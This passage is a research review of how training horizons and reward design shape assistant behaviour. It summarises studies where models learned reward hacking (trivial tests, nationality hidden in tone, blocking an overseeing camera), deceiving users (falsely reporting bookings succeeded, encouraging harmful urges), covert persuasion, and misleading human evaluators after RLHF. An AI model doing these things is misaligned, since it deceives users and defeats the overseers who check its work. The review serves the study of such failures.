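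Another option is to judge every reply by the user's original standards. In the report example, the second reply would then score 0.7 whether or not the user had stopped checking. Advising the user not to check would bring the total to 1.3 instead of 1.4, and would no longer improve the score on any horizon. But this rule would also hold people to views they had good reason to abandon. Judging by the user's final standards is riskier, because the converted Bob approves of his own conversion, so influencing him is optimal even on a horizon of one step. Hindsight ratings carry this risk whenever the advice changes the person giving the rating.

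Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either encourages some undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most careful one allows only policies that every possible version of the user would find at least as good as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only such policy is to do nothing.

### When short-sighted training looks ahead anyway

It is also hard to be sure that a training method has a short horizon. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, examine systems that can improve their scores by changing their own future inputs, such as a news recommender that makes its readers more predictable. They call the incentive to do this hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there.

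Krueger and colleagues' simplest test for this has two actions, one of which lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next reward by 1. A learner that maximises only the current reward should avoid that action, and simple short-sighted learners almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often chose that action, although each was still training on its immediate reward. A learner that gives up some reward now for more later tends to have a higher score when the worst are replaced, so the selection favours it.

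A company could create the same incentive without intending to. Suppose it trains every version of an assistant on single replies but releases the version whose users come back most often. That choice depends on how users behave over weeks, so it could favour an assistant that makes people dependent on it.

Even without this selection, another supposedly short-sighted learner gave up immediate reward 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last action, so it tended to make this sacrifice just when the previous one was raising its reward, and it credited the increase to the wrong step. Krueger and colleagues largely prevented both failures by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another. This didn't work well in their simulation of a news recommender.

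### An overseer's foresight in place of the model's

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep the horizon short and still reward replies that help later. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The policy chooses the action

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_{a}\,\big[r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a)\big],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer can be a person, a model of human judgement or even a research team. They have to base the estimate on their own prediction and must not wait to see what the action achieves.

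An overseer can approve a clarifying question because they understand why the answer will be useful. They have no reason to approve a reply that tells the user not to check sources, even if that reply would raise later ratings. Ordinary single-reply training already has a short horizon, so applying this idea to an assistant would mainly mean asking raters to think further ahead.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested MONA on reward hacking that takes more than one step. In each task, they gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also credited earlier actions with later rewards.

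- A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Its tests earned reward for being correct but not for being thorough. Ordinary training taught it to write trivial tests that poor code could pass, so its measured reward was high and its score on separate, better tests was low. MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.
- The same kind of model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on them from the rewritten text. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow was right 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in its tone. It described the same finances as "a very low debt-to-income ratio" for a Welsh applicant and as worrying for an English one. With MONA, the applicant's nationality had no effect on the decisions.
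- In a small grid world, an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the game after the first box, but the agent could block its view and score twice. With a long horizon the agent learned to do so, and with a horizon of one step it didn't.

The grid world also shows a trade-off. When Farquhar and colleagues made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without cheating.

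In another experiment on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's prediction with a simulation. A fixed copy of the model finished the task, and the result became the approval. The model again learned to hide the nationality in its summary, because the summary's tone influenced the fixed copy too. CollabLLM's reward also comes from simulated continuations, so limiting them to two turns doesn't by itself give it MONA's protection. Farquhar and colleagues say hindsight simulation has a similar weakness, although they accept that it addresses sycophancy.

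None of the three tasks involved a conversation with a user. They show that a model trained over a longer horizon can learn to exploit a flawed reward, but they don't show how often an assistant would do so by changing someone's mind.

### What overseers cannot foresee

MONA can reward only the good ideas that an overseer recognizes as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A policy trained on human approval would probably never have learned it. The researchers expect MONA to reduce performance and don't recommend it for today's systems, where developers can still usually detect and correct reward hacking.

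Conversation may not need moves as surprising as AlphaGo's Move 37, but raters' foresight is limited there too. Shani and colleagues trained on a judge's predictions, a method similar to MONA, and it usually did worse than training on whole conversations. But Acikgoz and colleagues got good results with criteria for a good question that didn't require predicting what would follow. An overseer may find it easier to recognize a useful question than to predict how a whole lesson will go.

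Approval from a trained model is harder to get right than approval from a perfect overseer. In the published grid-world results, agents given ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of games, while agents trained using MONA with perfect approval never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used a trained model to provide the approval instead. In the best version, the agents never cheated either, but they behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games. They trained for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, so they may have been too unskilled to cheat.

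### Manipulation on a short horizon

The best-known demonstration that training on user feedback can produce manipulation used conversations only one or two steps long. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

In a therapy setting where the model gave only one reply, users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and some of them rewarded encouragement. The model learned to identify those users from their background descriptions and encourage them, even when they made up only 2% of users, while giving sound advice to the rest. In a two-step booking task, the booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

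Another two-step task comes closer to the example of lowered standards. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it had a good experience and then rated the assistant more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. The training method may have been too weak to exploit long horizons, so this result doesn't show that they are safe.

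MONA would not prevent the failures in the therapy task, because the harmful reply earns its reward immediately. Farquhar and colleagues say the same of sycophancy in general. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), researchers generated several replies with a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used preference models to pick the best. The preference models sometimes favoured replies that could weaken a user's independence, such as by making a value judgement for them, over others that would not. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that rewarding the next turn generally favours agreement and validation at the expense of longer-term outcomes.

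### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The argument against long horizons also assumes that an assistant can change people enough to be worth the effort. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how far gradual steering changes real people's views. They built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial assistant and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, one group got a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group kept using the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

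| Result | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Median length of the passages naming basic income (words per conversation) | 54 | 212 |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. But even among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most opportunities received more than twice as many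 persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their views moved no further.

The steering also made participants in the covert group slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues then generated openly persuasive replies to 437 of the opening messages from covert conversations. A reward model rated the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher. Ordinary single-reply training would therefore tend to discourage open persuasion, the only kind that had much effect in the experiment.

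In the earlier formula, the experiment suggests that $g$ is small for occasional remarks about politics and that $c$ is not zero. That makes the incentive weaker than the two-step example implies but doesn't remove it. The chatbot followed a restrained instruction and had no training in persuasion. A model trained on later ratings could learn whatever worked, concentrate on susceptible users as Williams's models did, and produce changes that are easier to bring about than reversing someone's political view, which may include getting people to check less.

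### Whether the horizon or the reward is at fault

Defenders of longer horizons can answer that the problem comes from what the developer rewards. In the example with the report, the advice not to check raises the score only because the score comes from the user's own ratings. A judge applying a fixed standard of accuracy would give both later replies the same mark. Rewarding accurate beliefs, or basing the reward on an independent simulation of the outcome, would likewise remove the benefit of raising the user's hopes.

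*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence for this view. The team at Slingshot AI, which runs the mental-health chatbot Ash, trained a model to predict 39 aspects of users' later behaviour, such as agreeing, gaining an insight or returning within days. They then used different combinations of these predictions to choose replies in simulated conversations, and a separate model estimated how likely the user was to return.

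Choosing replies only for the user's agreement, which the researchers regard as sycophancy, raised predicted returns 95% as much as choosing them for a balanced mix of 26 signals. Choosing replies for a good relationship with the user also led people to write shorter messages, so signs of distress became rarer because people disclosed less. Rewarding long messages had the opposite effect and led users to dwell on their distress. The balanced mix raised appreciation and positive feelings without significantly changing distress. The method of choosing replies was the same each time, so the differences came from the signals, although these also covered different lengths of time.

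A better reward doesn't always stop a model from learning harmful behavior, however. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant in the booking task stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking. In MONA's programming and loan tasks, the reward didn't depend on any user's preferences, yet models trained with a longer horizon still learned to exploit gaps in it. Farquhar and colleagues' case for a short horizon is strongest where the reward has flaws that nobody has noticed, since a developer can't correct those by choosing a better score.

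### An experiment to separate the two

None of these studies varied both the horizon and the reward in conversations with users who can change. An experiment could do so by training copies of one model on horizons of one, two, four and eight replies, as in the grid world. For each horizon, it would train one copy on the simulated user's ratings and another on scores from a judge with a fixed standard. It would train one more copy with MONA, using a horizon of one reply and an overseer's forecast. Each copy would need the same number of training conversations, generated from its own earlier replies to avoid covariate shift.

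The simulated users would have a measurable standard, such as the share of planted errors they notice, and some of the assistant's remarks would lower it. The tasks would also leave out information the assistant could get only by asking. If the copies with longer horizons didn't learn to ask for it, their training would have failed, and a lack of manipulation would mean little. This check would avoid the ambiguity of Williams's ten-step trials.

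The main measurement would be how many errors users notice after the conversation compared with before. If the reward alone is at fault, users should become less careful only when their own ratings set the score. If the horizon is also at fault, they should become less careful on longer horizons even when the fixed judge sets the score. This could happen because a user who stops checking no longer raises problems that would lower the assistant's marks. Flattery would appear separately, as a gap between the user's rating and the judge's mark on a horizon of one. The MONA copy would show how much of the benefit of asking questions an overseer's forecast can preserve.

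## Does training on single replies cause the lack of grounding?

Many proposals for a new reward start from the claim that single-reply training has made assistants poor at grounding. The right remedy depends on whether this is true. If the cause is scoring each reply on its own, developers need to score replies by what follows them. If the preference data happen to penalize questions, better data may be enough. If the problem is that assistants lose track of long conversations, the remedy may have little to do with asking questions.

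### Model turns in human conversations

The claim rests mainly on *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, in which Shaikh and colleagues compared language models with people in the same conversations. They took 100 conversations each from collections of emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and told it to write the next message in that role. GPT-4 then labelled both the human's message and the model's as a clarifying question, a follow-up question, an acknowledgement or none of these.

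GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. That figure is the average of the shortfalls in follow-up questions (64.3%), acknowledgements (83.4%) and clarifying questions (84.8%), and the gap varied widely between collections. In emotional support, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 10.8% of its turns, compared with 27.9% for people. In the lessons, the rates were almost equal, at 11.6% and 12.0%. Even people rarely asked clarifying questions, doing so in 0.3% to 3.8% of turns.

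A model could match the human rate and still ask at the wrong moments. Shaikh and colleagues therefore also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of turns on which the model and the person both used an act or both did without it, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. With the follow-up rates from emotional support, chance alone would produce agreement on 67% of turns. The actual figure was about 71%, which gives a $\kappa$ of 0.12. Two people reached 0.36 on the same measure, so there is often more than one reasonable place to ask.

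### What changed during preference training

To look for the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model, in the usual two stages. They first fine-tuned it on UltraChat, a set of example conversations, and then applied DPO with UltraFeedback, a set of preferences supplied by a language model. They saved ten checkpoints in each stage and repeated the emotional-support test on each of them.

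The model's agreement with people ($\kappa$) showed no trend during supervised fine-tuning but fell over the course of DPO. The correlation between DPO training step and $\kappa$ was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifying questions. The rates at which the model used these acts changed less consistently.

| Emotional support | People | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
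|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions (share of turns) | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Acknowledgements (share of turns) | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| Clarifying questions (share of turns) | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Agreement on follow-up questions ($\kappa$) | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Agreement on acknowledgements ($\kappa$) | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Agreement on clarifying questions ($\kappa$) | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

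After DPO, the model's total rate of grounding acts rose from 32.6% to 36.0% of turns. It asked follow-up questions less often but used more acknowledgements and clarifying questions, though these were less well placed than before.

The margins of error for the model's agreement scores are between 0.08 and 0.16, so the last two columns alone would prove little, and the argument depends on the trend across checkpoints. The ten checkpoints aren't independent, though, because they come from one run and each continues from the one before. Anything that drifts steadily during the run will correlate with the training step. Shaikh and colleagues also started DPO from the supervised checkpoint with the highest agreement, and a score chosen for being the highest tends to be lower when measured again. This effect would explain a drop at the start more easily than a steady decline.

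UltraFeedback contains a clue about the mechanism. A question appears in 13.8% of the preferred answers and 18.4% of the rejected ones. This means about 43% of the answers containing a question were preferred, compared with the half expected if questions made no difference. The count includes every kind of question, even a polite offer of more help. A language model also chose the preferred answers, and people might choose differently.

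A second test partly addresses that last worry by showing that synthetic labels can't be the whole explanation. Shaikh and colleagues examined 7-billion-parameter Llama models that other researchers had trained on human preferences, including Anthropic's early collection. Grounding acts became 7.0% rarer with PPO and 12.1% rarer with DPO, and agreement with people fell by 39.0% and 42.5%, respectively.

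Shaikh and colleagues also tried a prompt that told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions and to acknowledge what the other person said. Follow-up questions rose to 42.3% of turns, 1.5 times the rate for people. Clarifying questions appeared in 1.2% of turns, but their placement matched people's slightly less than expected by chance. They conclude that prompting alone can't easily close the gap. This seems too pessimistic for follow-up questions. Agreement with people on where to ask them more than doubled, from 0.12 to 0.26, which was higher than for any other model tested, so GPT-3.5 could evidently place them better than it did by default.

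### Grounding in real chat logs

The roles in that experiment, such as supporter or persuader, differ from an assistant's usual work. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) labelled real users' conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. They compared these with MultiWOZ, a collection in which a person plays the assistant.

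| | AI assistant | Human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users' turns that clarify something | 6% | 3% |
| Assistants' turns that clarify something | 2% | 2% |
| Users' rate of follow-ups, relative to the assistant's | 15.6 times | 1.7 times |
| Assistants' turns that give far more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

The paper's best-known result is that language models clarified three times less often than the users in the same conversations and followed up sixteen times less often. But a user's role calls for more questions than an assistant's, and the human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns. The threefold gap therefore shows that users had a lot to clear up with an AI, not that the AI asked less than a human assistant would have. The difference in follow-ups holds up much better against MultiWOZ, although that dataset covers different tasks.

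Conversations that began badly also tended to continue badly. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn corrected or restated an earlier request was 12% at first, and 30% if the user's previous turn had done so. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. An early failure therefore predicts later ones without necessarily causing them. Suppose that a quarter of conversations have a 36% chance of failure at every turn, because the task is hard or the request is vague, and the rest have a 4% chance. The overall failure rate is then 12%, and the rate just after a failure is 28%, even though no failure affects the next turn.

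To test more models, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues built a benchmark called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. A forecasting model predicts from the opening message alone how the user will continue. If it predicts that the user will correct or clarify something, the assistant should ask a clarifying question. If it predicts that the user will build on the answer, the assistant should ask a follow-up question. Otherwise, the assistant should just answer. Models including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 23%, below the 33% that random choice would score. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was.

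The researchers then added an instruction to ask a question, but only for messages where a forecaster predicted trouble. With this help, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 54%. As in the GPT-3.5 experiment, the model could ask questions when prompted, but identifying when to ask was harder.

RIFTS is a noisy measure of that skill. The forecaster scores 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, though the benchmark uses only messages that it classified confidently and correctly. One message that supposedly needs a clarifying question is "What causes tailbone pain?", but many people who ask this would rather have a list of causes first. The published scores also cover only models from 2024 and early 2025. A related test covers newer models and measures whether they complete a task when the instructions arrive in pieces.

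### When instructions arrive over several turns

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into smaller ones. In one problem, a user asks how much profit a friend made on a house, and later messages supply the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the increase in value, with at most one fact in each. They ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. Performance was on average 39% lower with the split instructions than with the full ones. GPT-4.1's score fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 in mathematics.

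When the models received all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording didn't cause the drop in longer conversations. The scoring even favoured those conversations, since the assistant could answer at every turn and its best attempt counted. The models' best runs there were only about 16% worse than with the original instructions, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, filled in missing details with assumptions and then built on those answers. Warning the model that the user might reveal the task over several messages improved performance by only about 1%.

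Newer models still have the problem. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) also let the simulated user change details and switch tasks. Each conversation contained six such changes or additions and ended with the same request as the original problem.

| Accuracy, full instruction → changing conversation | Mathematics | Database queries | Web research | Coding |
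|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0% → 80.5% | 80% → 71% | 65% → 57% | 86% → 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% → 82.0% | 75% → 72% | 51% → 40% | 86% → 84% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5% → 79.5% | 75% → 68% | 55% → 52% | 86% → 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5% → 78.5% | 76% → 53% | 36% → 15% | 76% → 76% |

The coding results come from 50 problems, so GPT 5.5's loss there amounts to three problems. The loss in mathematics is more striking because the problems are easy for these models, and it barely changed across three OpenAI releases. GPT 5.1 scored 82.0% in the changing conversations, GPT 5.2 scored 83.0% and GPT 5.5 scored 80.5%. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (October 2026) again found that leading models did worse when users clarified, rejected or revised something than when they gave the equivalent task in one message.

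These tests measure a possible consequence of poor grounding, but they provide little evidence of how training causes it. All the models had already had some form of post-training. The simulated users also supply the missing facts whether or not the assistant asks, so asking a good question helps little. A model that would ask at the right times can still fail by misusing what the user has told it.

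### A mismatch between what users mean and what models assume

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider guessing early a sensible strategy for a model trained to be helpful. They think problems start when the guess is wrong and the user responds by adding another detail. The user may mean this as a correction, but the model treats it as approval and continues with its guess.

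One test of the idea used a second model, a mediator, which rewrote the conversation as one complete request before the assistant answered. The mediator followed rules that another model had drawn from a few failed conversations and the full instructions that had succeeded. GPT-5.2's average score rose from 48.5 to 72.6, GPT-4o-mini's from 53.6 to 73.9 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 60.8 to 81.9. Each gain closed about three fifths of the gap between the model's score in conversation and its score with the full instructions. A memory tool that retrieved facts from earlier in the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 56.5, so forgetting was probably not the main problem.

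Liu and colleagues also argue that bigger models and better training can't close the gap, because the user's words leave out information the model needs. Information is missing after the first message, but the user has supplied all of it by the last one, and the mediator succeeds using the same transcript as the assistant. The mediator's instructions include a rule to use only the details the user provided and ignore the AI's responses, so much of the improvement could come from removing the assistant's own mistakes from the input.

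### Relying on earlier replies

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o read conversations that ended in a wrong answer and classify the cause. It attributed 70% to 90% of the errors to the tested model's previous replies. That share is probably too high for failed conversations in general, because the researchers used only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time with full information, which leaves out many ordinary reasoning errors.

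They then trained small models to answer correctly at the end of such conversations. If $m$ is the final reply, made up of $n$ tokens, its reward is

$$R = R_v + \alpha\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(m_t \mid i_{\text{full}},\, m_{<t}\big)\right)^{1/n}.$$

$R_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term measures how likely the original model would be to write the same reply if given the full instruction $i_{\text{full}}$ in one message. This term rewards the model for replying as though its earlier attempts weren't there. The weight $\alpha$ is small enough that the second term can't outweigh correctness. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 7B, which was trained only on mathematics.

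| Training | Mathematics, facts added gradually | Mathematics, facts corrected | Code, facts added gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 66.9% | 31.2% |
| Reward for a correct answer only | 80.3% | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Both terms | 85.7% | 82.2% | 35.0% |

Both kinds of training score one reply to a fixed conversation, without considering later turns. Rewarding correct answers alone produced at least three quarters of the improvement in mathematics. Training can therefore correct much of this failure without looking ahead, if the model practises on suitable conversations and the reward measures the right thing.

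CollabLLM's training, which does take later turns into account, gave no benefit on the same kind of task. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in the gradual mathematics conversations was 44.3% before this training and 43.3% after it, compared with 65.4% with Chen and colleagues' method. The comparison favours their method because the users in these conversations volunteer every fact, and CollabLLM mainly teaches a model to draw facts out.

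Changing the earlier replies and seeing what happens gives stronger evidence than classifying errors afterwards. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. When given the instructions in pieces, the models scored 13.7 to 22.4 points lower out of 100 than when given the full instruction, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least. The researchers then replaced every earlier assistant reply with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had each model rewrite its final answer.

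Deleting the replies raised the average score by only 2.7 points. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, it made 51% of the failed conversations succeed but 15% of the successful ones fail. Scores for calling software functions rose by 22.3 points, whereas scores for writing code fell by 13.3, presumably because a draft program is useful even when it needs changes. Some answers would have changed anyway, since a model can give different answers to the same input. But in 40 conversations with one of the models, Qwen3-14B, deleting the replies did much better than running the last turn again unchanged.

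A model's earlier replies can mislead it, but they also contain work that it needs. The assistant therefore has to find the mistake and undo it, and sometimes the easiest way is to ask the user. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes a program that estimates which of the assistant's interpretations ruled out what the user wanted. The program drops an interpretation that is very probably wrong and asks the user to confirm one that is only doubtful. After a failed attempt, this cut the number of further turns by 46% to 79% compared with the best alternative tested. The request for confirmation is a grounding act that repairs a misunderstanding, although it comes from a separate program and the assistant gets no new training.

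### A shortage of conversations in the training data

The simplest explanation, from Graf and colleagues, is that models get little practice at anything longer than a single exchange. Their *TURNWISE* test compares a model's replies with and without earlier exchanges, and adding synthetic conversations to the training data narrowed the gap. With the same training objective, the Olmo 3 model scored 35.0% without any synthetic conversations and 44.2% with 20,000 of them in the DPO stage, twice as many as in the results described earlier.

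Another of Graf and colleagues' results bears more directly on the causal claim. The model scored 30.1% before any preference training and 35.0% after DPO on single exchanges alone. If preference training on single exchanges harmed conversation in general, the score should have fallen.

This result is consistent with the decline that Shaikh and colleagues observed, because the two tests measure different skills. *TURNWISE* never requires the assistant to ask anything, so a model could write better replies late in a conversation and still ask fewer useful questions.

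### Separating the horizon from the data

Preference training probably makes some grounding acts rarer and less well placed. Shaikh and colleagues found this with two families of models, with synthetic and human preferences, and with both DPO and PPO. But it can't explain the whole shortage. Before DPO, their Mistral model asked clarifying questions in only 0.5% of turns, against 3.1% for people, and fewer than 12% of its training examples contained a question by the assistant. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues point to an even earlier source, which is that models tend to follow instructions even without training to do so, perhaps because the web contains so many instructional texts.

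There is less evidence that the short horizon in particular is to blame. In the DPO experiment, the amount of preference training varied across checkpoints, but every preference concerned a single reply and the data always favoured answers without questions. Preferences between whole conversations could have the same effect if the judges disliked questions. Conversely, single-reply ratings from people who valued good questions might increase grounding, as Acikgoz and colleagues' training on criteria for clear and specific questions suggests.

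Several studies described earlier changed the training objective. In CollabLLM's ablation, looking ahead made the assistant more interactive, but a longer horizon can add questions even if something other than single-reply training made them rare. Suh and colleagues compared copies of one model trained on single replies and on whole conversations, but the copies also learned from different conversations. *Regressing the Relative Future* separated those two changes, but it measured which replies a judge preferred and didn't count grounding acts.

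Shani and colleagues came closest to varying only what the rater sees. Their teacher models did about equally well whether the judge predicted a reply's effect or saw it simulated. But the judge was a language model told to think ahead, which ordinary raters may not do, and the study again measured the judged quality of a lesson.

None of these studies makes the comparison needed to test the causal claim. Such a comparison would use one supervised model and one set of paired replies, many of them pairing a question with a direct answer. Some raters would see only the replies. Others would also see how the conversation went on with users who meant different things, and would rate how well those users fared on average. Researchers would then train copies of the model on each set of labels, using the same algorithm and number of steps, and repeat each run several times. They would also train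 one copy on randomly shuffled labels, to measure how much further training alone changes the model, and another on single-reply labels reweighted so that questions win as often as they lose.

The test would use requests with and without missing information, and record whether each copy asks questions when it should and whether real users then get the help they wanted. If only the copy trained on the raters' short view loses the ability to ask when needed, the short horizon is the cause. If the reweighted copy also keeps this ability, developers could fix the problem by reweighting the data, without changing the horizon. If all the copies decline equally, including the one with shuffled labels, the decline during DPO had little to do with what raters prefer.

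## Does users' approval track what they come to believe?

However far ahead developers look, someone has to judge whether a conversation went well, and the user is the easiest person to ask. If people gave their highest ratings to the conversations that left them best informed, developers could reward approval and would have little need for belief tests or hindsight ratings. But shoppers in the study by Liang and colleagues rated two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought, which casts doubt on whether people rate conversations this way.

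Users may approve of an inaccurate reply because they don't notice the error, or because they prefer it to a more accurate one even when they could tell the difference. Giving users better ways to check replies would help them notice errors, but it wouldn't stop them from preferring replies that agree with them. Ratings that track accuracy fairly well in ordinary use may also stop doing so once a developer trains a model to raise them.

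### When training makes errors harder to spot

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this change on two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs for difficult coding problems. People then judged whether the output was correct, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after RLHF. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. The ten who judged programs, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

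Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model twice, with different reward models. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare replies from two models. For programming, the researchers had noticed that evaluators usually tried two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

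| | Answers, reward from judged arguments | Answers, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judgements that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong output that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely rose in any of the three cases. With the first reward, people misjudged more answers than they would have by chance. Evaluators took at least as much care with the trained model's programs as with the untrained model's, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

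The trained models had become better at defending mistakes. Their arguments contradicted themselves less often, and the evidence they invented looked more credible. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one example, the evaluator found the untrained model's mistake just by reading its code. The trained model's program passed all three of the evaluator's tests but only 32.6% of the full test set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.1%.

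Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, using the known answers and the full set of tests. This time accuracy improved, and people's acceptance of wrong output rose much less. But approval rose only slightly or fell. The question-answering model was not rewarded for explaining itself well, so its arguments often left people unsure. A developer who compared the models by approval would have favoured the more convincing ones over the more accurate ones.

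The models were small, and the evaluators worked under time limits on output they would never have to use. Automatic correctness checks would also remove much of the incentive in tasks like these. But each judgement concerned a single reply, so the failure came from the limits of what people could check rather than from a short horizon. Longer conversations rated by the same people could have the same problem.

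### Novices with an agreeable chatbot

When an evaluator makes a mistake, users do not necessarily come to believe it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested users' beliefs before and after they worked with a chatbot. The 24 participants, undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning, each tried to fix two faulty model-training programs, using a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1 and received a list of the user's apparent misconceptions. One had instructions to agree with the user, while the other had no such instructions and usually corrected the misconceptions. When a question contained no misconception, the two chatbots were about equally accurate.

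Before and after each session, participants rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Their score was the average of these ratings, with the sign reversed for false statements. Scores improved significantly with the corrective chatbot but not with the agreeable one. People got about the same number of statements right with either chatbot, so the difference was mainly in how strongly they held correct and incorrect beliefs. Frequent chatbot users were less affected.

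The difference in the work was much larger. Participants achieved 49% of the possible improvement in their program's performance with the corrective chatbot, but only 5% with the agreeable one, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They spent 47% of their interactions with the agreeable chatbot following unhelpful advice, compared with 3% with the corrective one.

Yet participants rated the two about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. Only seven of the 24 described a difference related to agreement. Twelve noticed no difference, and five mentioned something else, such as formatting or tone. Some blamed themselves for asking poor questions. The study found a large difference in results, but with so few participants it could have missed a modest difference in ratings.

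Participants did rate the corrective chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives, and they thought their program had improved more with it. Asking people about the result therefore showed a difference that was missed by asking about the assistant. Correcting users can also lower their approval of an assistant. One participant insisted that a model wasn't overfitting (memorizing its training examples), ignored the chatbot's correct advice and later called the chatbot unreliable because it had disagreed.

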